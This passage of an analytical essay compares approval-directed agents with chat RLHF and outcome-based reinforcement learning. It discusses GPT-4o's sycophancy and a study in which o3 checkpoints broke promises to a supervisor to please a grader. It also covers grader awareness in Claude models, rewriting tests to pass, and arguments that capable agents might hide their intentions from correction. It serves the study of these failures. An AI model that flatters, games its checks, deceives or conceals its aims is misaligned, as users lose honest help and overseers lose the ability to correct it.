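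OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly on how new the use of thumbs feedback was. In its first post, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it already used this feedback to teach its models, and blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, took the second account to mean that OpenAI had never before used the thumbs as an additional reward. He thought including thumbs-up data at all was risky.

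OpenAI's tests did not catch the update's sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, usage data and feedback had made the problem clear, so OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

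In Christiano's terms, OpenAI gave more weight to a worse overseer. Users take about a second to give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and they are the people being flattered. OpenAI's considered judgement was different, since its published guidelines for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy. The episode is therefore strong evidence that the training did not meet the second condition, that ratings be carefully considered.

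The GPT-4o sycophancy episode is much weaker evidence on whether the model predicted anyone's approval. New rewards would have changed its behaviour whether it acted from habit or from such predictions. OpenAI reduced much of the harm by changing the model's instructions before replacing it, but an instruction can suppress a habit as easily as it can alter a prediction of what people want. OpenAI saw cases where memory made the flattery worse, as one might expect if the model tailored its replies to what it knew of each user, but had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy in general.

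### Half-hearted or eager to please

Christiano predicted in *Approval directed agents* that if Hugh, the overseer, were apathetic and looked at proposals only superficially, the agent would "just behave lackadaisically". He expected people to notice the mistake quickly, unless Hugh deliberately approved of actions that hid it.

An agent would be half-hearted if carelessness made the ratings uninformative. If an overseer gives 0.8 to every reply about the bill program, the agent has no reason to prefer a better reply. But hurried raters systematically give too much credit to agreement, confidence and neat explanations, so a model trained on their ratings gets better at all of these. GPT-4o flattered users heavily, and the programs in Wen and colleagues' study did well on exactly the simple tests that evaluators thought to write. Christiano allowed for such errors in his remarks on Hugh's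 mistaken ratings.

Christiano's prediction that people would notice faults did better for GPT-4o, whose fault was plain within three days of its release to a very large number of users. It did badly in Wen and colleagues' experiment, where each evaluator saw an answer once and training made the mistakes harder to spot. No one found a model concealing a goal of its own in either case, the failure Christiano feared from goal-directed agents. The models misled people, but the results can be explained without assuming that they planned to.

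### Models that track their graders

Researchers can test whether a model acts on predicted ratings by changing what it believes about the rater and checking whether its behaviour follows. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this with OpenAI models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of a model on invented news articles, memos and papers. In the documents for one copy, OpenAI's automatic grader rewards a certain coding style while users prefer the alternative. In the documents for the other copy, these preferences are swapped.

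The opposition matters because a model that learned only the grader's taste might assume that users share it, and adopt the style to please them. If $R$ is how often a copy uses style $f$, the measure is

$$R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{users don't})-R(\text{users want } f,\ \text{grader doesn't})$$

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. In other pairs of copies, the grader conflicts with OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law.

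The team applied the method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3, before any safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew during the run. Gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the model was not simply becoming more responsive to everyone's wishes.

In a further test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, which it then needed to finish its task. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when the grader rewarded honesty and leadership wanted the task finished. The gap was 78 points, compared with 16 for an early version (40% against 24%). In one example chosen by the researchers, the late version's reasoning included both leadership's view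 that any broken commitment was a failure and the prediction that the grader would run tests, which being honest would mean failing. It then made the promise and broke it.

This is the best evidence that a language model can choose by predicted rating. But the model predicted an automatic grader's score and overrode OpenAI's leadership, the party in the experiment that most resembles Hugh. This seems to be a different design rather than approval-direction with a terrible overseer, because the model set aside what it believed its developers would approve of in favour of what it expected to score well.

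*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives an even clearer example. When a user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number, alongside a stray block of data suggesting that a grader rewarded even numbers, the model answered 4.

The evidence is limited to one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the versions tested were not the o3 that OpenAI released. When the team trained models to favour a known party, the method usually identified that party, but it had trouble with a model trained to please users. The results for models trained to cheat on tests are reassuring about the method. One such version of OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-120b had an average gap of 86 points on one coding style, against 33 for the original. In a version of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 trained to cheat more mildly,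 the gap rose from 2 to 15.

Studies of models' internal activity provide similar evidence. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, in cases where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, researchers found internal representations that distinguished easily cheated tasks from others. When they suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward, so the representation was helping it score well. This does not show that the model put the grader before the user.

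### How much of this applies to chat

These models had all been trained on tasks with automatic graders, so they don't show what chat RLHF produces by itself. Højmark and colleagues suggest that in ordinary chat a model may rely on rules of thumb about satisfying users, and think explicitly about graders only on tasks that resemble its training.

Records of models in use fit that suggestion. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya searched for reasoning about feedback or oversight that went beyond the task as presented. They confirmed it in about 0.03% of the ChatGPT turns they sampled. On an impossible coding task, the rate was 62.1% late in o3's capabilities training and 58.3% in the released model. On a task that tempted the model to falsify records, the rate of such reasoning fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between those two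 versions, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The released model may have behaved better for better reasons, or it may have stopped writing such thoughts down. Likewise, the low ChatGPT rate doesn't rule out unwritten predictions of what users will like.

Some observers doubt that even the coding models are trying to please a judge. One argues in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* that it is nearly impossible to get Claude Opus to act on facts that should matter to a model trying to satisfy the user, or trying to convince a foolish judge that it had. To this critic, the model seems to be obeying an overpowering urge. A reply in the discussion cites Højmark and colleagues' experiment, where behaviour did change in response to new information about the grader. Both could be right, since a model can have stubborn habits in one kind of task and adapt to its grader in another.

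Researchers do not seem to have published a test that gives two copies of a model, trained only on preferences between chat replies, opposite beliefs about what raters and users want. One copy would believe that raters favour warmth while users want bluntness, and the other would believe the reverse. If both copies wrote alike, the more likely explanation would be habit or a fixed idea of what helps people. If each copy wrote in the style it believed raters favoured, despite what it believed users wanted, the model would be choosing by predicted ratings. Researchers could then test whether it still did so when it believed that nobody would rate the reply.

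## What outcome-based reinforcement learning replaced

The OpenAI models that put what a grader would reward ahead of what their developers wanted had been trained on tasks with automatic checks, which InstructGPT's training did not use. Companies that let anyone download their models have described this change in some detail. The change was in fact several changes, and only some of them could have removed anything approval-directed from chat RLHF.

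### Which tasks moved to checkers

Mathematics and programming were the obvious tasks to move to outcome-based reinforcement learning, because their results are easy to check. Developers give mostly practical reasons for the change. *K2-Think* (2025), on a reasoning model from Abu Dhabi, presents training directly for correctness as simpler and cheaper than RLHF. Its developers used nearly 92,000 checkable prompts in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), from the software company JetBrains, explains that every prompt in the training set had an unambiguous check, so JetBrains didn't need a reward model, whose errors might have obscured the useful signal.

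According to *GLM-4.5* (2025), from the Chinese company Zhipu, RLHF taught models to follow instructions, and mathematics and programming contests later brought out their reasoning. Zhipu then extended the method to agents that search the web and write code, again because a program could check their work.

Requests without an exact check mostly stayed with some kind of learned judgement. DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, kept preference-based reward models for general requests in its final stage. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba, describes three kinds of reward:

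- Rules check things like whether a reply has the right format.
- When a reference answer exists, another language model compares the reply with it, which avoids failing a correct answer for its wording.
- For other requests, a reward model trained on human preferences scores the reply, mainly to make the model more helpful and engaging.

A later Zhipu model was trained with a similar mixture. According to *GLM-5* (2026), the model's general training aimed at emotional intelligence as well as correctness, and used replies written by human experts as examples of good style.

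NVIDIA has changed how it combines training on checked results with RLHF. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), published in April, it trained the model on checked results first, then on software engineering in a separate stage, and then with RLHF to improve instruction-following, robustness and the general quality of interaction. By October, in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA was running both methods together and sending each sample to either a checker or a reward model. A C++ program, for instance, got 1 for full credit on its tests and 0 otherwise.

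*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) came between the two and describes a single stage of "Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward" for everything from mathematics to safety and chat. Most chat replies can't be checked exactly, so "verifiable" must either apply to only some of their features or include looser judgements. The name of a training stage therefore doesn't reliably indicate who or what gave the scores.

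*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a larger break with InstructGPT's method. DeepSeek still used rules and tests where they worked. For everything else, it wrote rubrics and had a language model judge each attempt against them, in place of the usual reward model that learns a single score from many human comparisons. DeepSeek trained the same network to write the attempts and to judge them. This approach needed only a small set of human annotations.

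DeepSeek also stopped mixing rewards at the end of training. It trained more than ten specialist models and then had one student learn from them all, by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{i} w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight that DeepSeek gives that specialist. The student writes its own text and learns to choose each next token as the relevant specialist would. It gets no rewards at this stage, so any approval or test results behind its behaviour reached it secondhand, through models that it learned to imitate.

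Mixing rewards in one stage can go wrong. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which describes a model for Indian languages, reports an attempt to give 70% of prompts to a judge model and 30% to yes-or-no checkers. The usual algorithm learns by comparing several attempts at one prompt, so it learns nothing when they all pass or all fail. Nemotron 3 Ultra's training used 16 attempts per prompt. At that number, a model that solves a task 95% of the time will pass every attempt about 44% of the time. The Indic model's training discarded between 35% and 49% of the checkers' groups of attempts but none of the judge's, which would have raised the judge's share of the groups from 70% to about 80%. The mix failed, and the team trained its released model without the judge.

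Less is known about OpenAI's reasoning models. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* complained in late 2024 that credible reports on how OpenAI had trained o3 were hard to find. Outsiders had to guess at even the basic design of o1. Abram Demski's *o1 is a bad idea* assumes that o1's training rewarded whatever led to better answers, but one commenter thought OpenAI had probably scored the steps of its reasoning as well. If the commenter was right, o1's training was closer to approval of reasoning than chat RLHF had been.

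### Four changes

The scores in chat RLHF reflected human judgement, but only that of hurried contractors, as predicted by a reward model. In mathematics and code, automatic checkers replaced that judgement. For open-ended requests, DeepSeek's method replaced most of it with a model's judgement.

A model that reasons before it scores may examine a reply more thoroughly than a contractor would, and in that respect could come closer to Hugh's long consideration. But Christiano wanted AI helpers to assist an overseer who made the final decision, and DeepSeek's judge makes the decision itself. The same network also writes the replies, so if it misunderstands the bug in the bill program, it will probably approve its own mistake.

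Model judges have other weaknesses. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) cites research in which they were badly overconfident, were influenced by the order of the options and could be fooled by a single token. The paper proposes a judge whose scores match its accuracy, so that about 80% of the replies it scores at 0.8 are correct. Such a judge would suit approval-direction well, because Arthur maximizes an expected rating. A judge that gives 1 to a reply with only a 60% chance of being right rates it as if it were certain to be right.

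InstructGPT's labellers rated replies that nobody had used, so chat RLHF did use foresight approval, meaning that the score came before the results. Outcome-based reinforcement learning, despite its name, didn't change this in mathematics, because a checker that compares an answer with the known one doesn't observe any consequence of giving that answer. A checker that runs a program does observe what the program does, though normally in a closed test environment. The score depends on real consequences mainly when an agent has changed something, such as a set of files, and the checker inspects the result.

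Christiano never made foresight a condition, and chat training had already begun to rely on it less. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in the GPT-4o update came from users who had read the reply and might have acted on it.

Scored episodes have grown longer since InstructGPT, whose replies could be up to 1,000 tokens long. Training for Nemotron 3 Ultra started with a limit of 48,000 tokens, later raised to 64,000, and DeepSeek built systems for reinforcement learning on sequences of a million tokens. Much of the extra length is reasoning. If the task is a single question, the episode still ends with one answer, and the model gains nothing by influencing the next question. But an agent's early steps change the situation in which it takes its later ones.

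Chat RLHF therefore had a short horizon, which is lost when models are trained on long agent tasks. But the horizon was short because each reply was treated as an episode, not because the training used human ratings. The Atari agents of 2017 were also trained on human judgments, yet they optimized reward over many steps.

Chat RLHF had least to lose in oversight of the model's reasoning. Labellers read the reply but couldn't see what went on inside the network, so they couldn't approve or disapprove of it. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, which in principle gives an overseer more to judge.

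Developers have mostly not used that opportunity to judge what the reasoning says. In R1's last stage, DeepSeek scored helpfulness on the final summary alone, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but it included the reasoning when it scored harmlessness. DeepSeek-V4's training applied length penalties, which affect only how much a model reasons. The Indic team's judge never saw the hidden reasoning, and the reasoning's length drifted during training. When the team rewarded the shortest reasoning, the average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's score went up.

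There is also an argument for not scoring the reasoning. A commenter on *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* proposed training a reasoning model without any safety reward, so that it would have no incentive to hide its thoughts, and using a second model to turn those thoughts into a safe reply. This would give up Christiano's aim of approved reasoning, but scoring the written reasoning might only teach a model to write reasoning that looks approved.

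### Rewards from the world

Silver and Sutton want to go much further than laboratories have gone so far. They object that human prejudgement prevents an agent from discovering strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. Christiano illustrated this limit with chess. He accepted it as a drawback of approval-direction and hoped to raise the limit by helping the overseer, whereas Silver and Sutton want to remove it by measuring results.

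The best example in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" is AlphaProof, a mathematics program from Google DeepMind. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written over many years, then generated 100 million more using a system that checks proofs. No group of human raters could have judged so many, and a proof counted if it passed the check, whether or not anyone liked it.

Silver and Sutton also want agents to learn from streams of experience that last for months or years. They criticize today's chat models for addressing only the current exchange. A health assistant, for example, could track a user's sleep and activity over many months. It could take a step that brought no immediate benefit, or even did some short-term harm, if that step helped in the long run.

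To keep such an agent useful, they suggest letting the user shape the reward. Someone who asks to get fitter might get a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and the system would adjust this formula according to how satisfied the user was. In symbols, with $\phi$ for the adjustable part of the reward and $U$ for the user's feedback, the scheme is roughly

$$\max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}\big[U(\pi_\phi)\big]\quad\text{where}\quad \pi_\phi=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_\phi(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

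Human approval is still the top-level aim here, but it applies to the reward formula. The agent maximizes total $r_\phi$, whether or not the user would approve of each step. By Christiano's distinction, the agent is goal-directed, with a goal that people can edit.

Silver and Sutton see this editing as a safety feature because, if an agent started to turn everything into paperclips, people would become concerned and the reward would change long before the Earth's resources ran out. They acknowledge that long-running agents give people fewer chances to intervene and that moving away from human ways of thinking may make systems harder to interpret.

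Steven Byrnes replied that this leaves the main problem unsolved. If every available formula based on heart rate, sleep and steps would lead a very capable agent to do something terrible, such as forcing the user to exercise forever, choosing cleverly among them doesn't help. He agrees that developers can correct today's systems by watching for bad behaviour and changing the reward. But he expects this to fail once an agent is good enough at planning to foresee the correction, because it can hide its intentions until nobody can stop it.

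Byrnes considers rewarding only short-term results, such as the user's fitness over the next hour. This might remove the motive for long-term schemes, but it would also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. He thinks, with regret, that an AI with general human-level ability probably needs long-term goals.

His objection applies whether the reward comes from the world or from a person. An agent that maximized the sum of its user's ratings over several years would have the same reason to hide its intentions. He also doesn't believe that approval made earlier chat models safe. He attributes their apparent kindness mainly to pretraining, where they picked up human ways of behaving by learning to continue human text. He would expect an agent that got nearly all its behaviour from reinforcement learning to lack those ways of behaving, whoever gave the rewards.

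Byrnes's criticism concerns agents that don't exist yet. In the discussion of his reply, he guessed that o3's dishonesty was a minor training fault that companies would soon correct, since they could penalize lying as easily as they rewarded correct answers. The models that later prioritized a grader suggest that the fault was harder to fix than he expected, although they were versions of o3 from before its safety training.

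### Imitation and dense feedback

Demski's argument about o1 concerns a real system and also starts from something other than approval. In *o1 is a bad idea*, he writes that earlier models were, roughly, doing what they appeared to be doing. When someone asked ChatGPT for help with their taxes, it was basically trying to help, and when someone asked GPT-4 to reason step by step, the steps were in some weak sense how it reached its answer. Training for correct answers weakens this link between what a model appears to be doing and what it is doing, because it reinforces any text that leads to a right answer, including private shorthand or phrases that happen to prompt the model well.

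In the discussion below his post, Demski called human imitation a relatively safe thing to train for and worried that the industry was moving away from it. He also contrasted RLHF, where feedback is very dense, with chess, where a player learns only at the end whether it has won. Sparse feedback gives a system more room to adopt intermediate aims of its own, such as gaining resources, because those aims help it win. He thought o1 was a move towards sparse feedback like that in chess.

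A critic doubted that sparse feedback would matter, arguing that training with it would be too slow to compete. The critic was thinking of goals that take a year or more, with no feedback along the way. Demski replied that he had not meant feedback nearly that sparse.

*GLM-4.5* credits automatic checks with supplying "dense, reliable rewards" for Zhipu's agents. This seems to contradict Demski, but the two probably mean different things by "dense". A checker costs little to run, so developers can score as many attempts as they like. But each score may cover far more text. At the maximum lengths, InstructGPT got one score per 1,000 tokens and Nemotron 3 Ultra got one per 64,000. The scores can also be less informative, as the Indic team found when its checkers gave every attempt at a prompt the same result.

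Demski is therefore right that something changed, but neither property he names is among the five conditions. Approval-direction can work even with very sparse feedback, as in Christiano's system that rarely consulted a person. But each consultation concerned one decision, so the system never had to work out which of thousands of steps had led to a score.

The discussion under *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* addresses whether RLHF and training for results differ in kind. The author had written that reinforcement learning explicitly trains models to plan ahead, which makes strategic deception more likely. A critic asked why this didn't apply equally to RLHF, which the author was willing to accept.

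The author gave two answers. The first is that RLHF is meant to make models helpful and adds little to their abilities, whereas the training of o1 and o3 is meant to make them more capable. The second is that planning is much more useful for solving hard problems than for writing text that a user will like. Only the second answer describes a difference in how the training works, and that difference is a matter of degree, since a long report for a demanding reader may take more planning than an easy sum.

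Elsewhere in the discussion, the author linked reinforcement learning to planning because it credits every token for the rewards that come after it, whereas a model learning to predict text is scored only on the next token. This is a difference in kind between reinforcement learning and imitation, but it doesn't distinguish outcome-based reinforcement learning from chat RLHF, which credits tokens in the same way.

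The critic also thought that training for results could make models easier to oversee. A large model might learn to do a certain kind of arithmetic without writing out the steps, while a small one has to write them out. The small model's steps would then probably show how it gets its answers, and researchers could test this by altering the steps and seeing whether its answers get worse. The author replied that a model can write out steps without this kind of training. The critic doubted that such models would ever be good enough at long problems for laboratories to prefer them.

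Another participant observed that OpenAI was rewarding correct answers to questions, not real-world results, so the usual fears were "not fully in play". The author agreed that training on real-world results would be far more dangerous, and expected it to become common. If they are right, the most important distinction is between two kinds of outcome-based training, one for answering questions and one for carrying out long tasks.

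### A sum with a known answer

A simple question might ask how much each of six friends pays when they share a bill of £84 plus a 12.5% service charge. The total is £94.50, so each pays £15.75. A checker gives 1 to any reply that ends with £15.75 and 0 to any other.

Hugh would also want the answer to be £15.75, however long he thought about it. If the right answer is all he cares about, his considered rating equals the checker's score for every reply:

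$$R(x,y)=r_{\text{check}}(x,y)\quad\text{for all } y$$

Training on the two then has the same optimum. A hurried labeller might do worse than the checker, for example by accepting a well-explained answer of £14.00 that leaves out the service charge. Somebody worked out the correct answer in advance, so in a sense the checker applies that person's considered judgement.

The two scores differ if Hugh also cares about the working. He might give 1 to a right answer with clear working, 0.8 to a right answer with muddled working, and 0.2 to a right answer reached through two mistakes that cancel out. The checker gives all three a 1. The reply Hugh rates highest still gets the checker's top score, but training on that score doesn't favor it over the others. A formal proof checker like AlphaProof's reduces this difference because it rejects any proof with an invalid step, but it doesn't measure whether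 a person would find the proof illuminating.

A model may also find the answer without thinking about anyone's opinion, in which case it isn't approval-directed on the strict reading. The distinction makes little practical difference for a sum like this one, as with the choice between Christiano's two boxes.

### A project of 200 steps

Now suppose an agent has to turn the bill program into an app. It takes about 200 steps, reading files, editing code and running tests, then gets a reward of 1 if all the project's tests pass and 0 if they don't.

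At step 40, a test of the rounding code fails. The agent can repair the code, which gives it a 70% chance of passing all the final tests, or rewrite the test so that it always passes, which raises that chance to 95%. If Hugh were asked then, he would rate the repair 0.9 and the rewrite 0.05. (All numbers are invented.) An approval-directed agent would repair the code, while an agent that maximizes its expected final score would rewrite the test.

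Developers can prevent this trick by scoring the app with their own copy of the tests. Rewriting the agent's copy then has no effect on the score, and repairing the code becomes the better choice for both agents. But this works only for tricks the developers have thought of. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) favours checked rewards over RLHF for writing fast code for graphics chips, but still warns that models can find loopholes in a checker and get high rewards without solving the task.

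Foresight approval also has drawbacks in a project like this. At step 60 the agent might want to reorganize the app's data storage, and Hugh might see no need. If the change later makes the rest of the work much easier, training on the final score will reinforce it, whereas an agent guided by Hugh's rating at step 60 would have left the storage alone. Silver and Sutton want to avoid this sort of loss.

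Replacing the checker with a person who judges the work at the end wouldn't restore foresight approval. It could still count as approval-direction on the broad reading, since Christiano allowed an overseer to let a task run and then score it. An overseer who read the record of all 200 steps could mark the project down for the rewritten test. But she would have to find that step, and training on her scores would reward the agent for making it hard to find.

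| Condition | The sum, checked by its answer | The project, scored only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Actions are what is rated | Met, if the answer counts as the action | Met only if all 200 steps count as one action |
| The rating is a considered one | Met in effect, if the right answer is all that matters | Not met; the tests cover only what their writers thought of |
| The agent chooses by predicted rating | Met on the broad reading, where the score matches the overseer's | Not met, because the score can differ sharply from the overseer's |
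| The agent does not act to gain later ratings | Met between questions | Not met between steps |
| Internal reasoning is approved | Not met | Not met |

On the sum, the checker meets every condition at least as well as chat RLHF does, and it does better on considered ratings. Developers replaced human raters with something closer to the judgement that Christiano wanted from an overseer, so "abandonment" is the wrong word for this change.

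Outcome-based reinforcement learning replaced a separate score for each reply with one score for hundreds of steps, which gives a model a reason to take early steps that its overseer would reject. Chat RLHF shared that separate scoring with approval-direction, so this is a real loss. But developers did not switch from training agents on people's approval of each step. Even WebGPT, the preference-trained model most like today's agents, got scores for finished answers, not for browsing steps.
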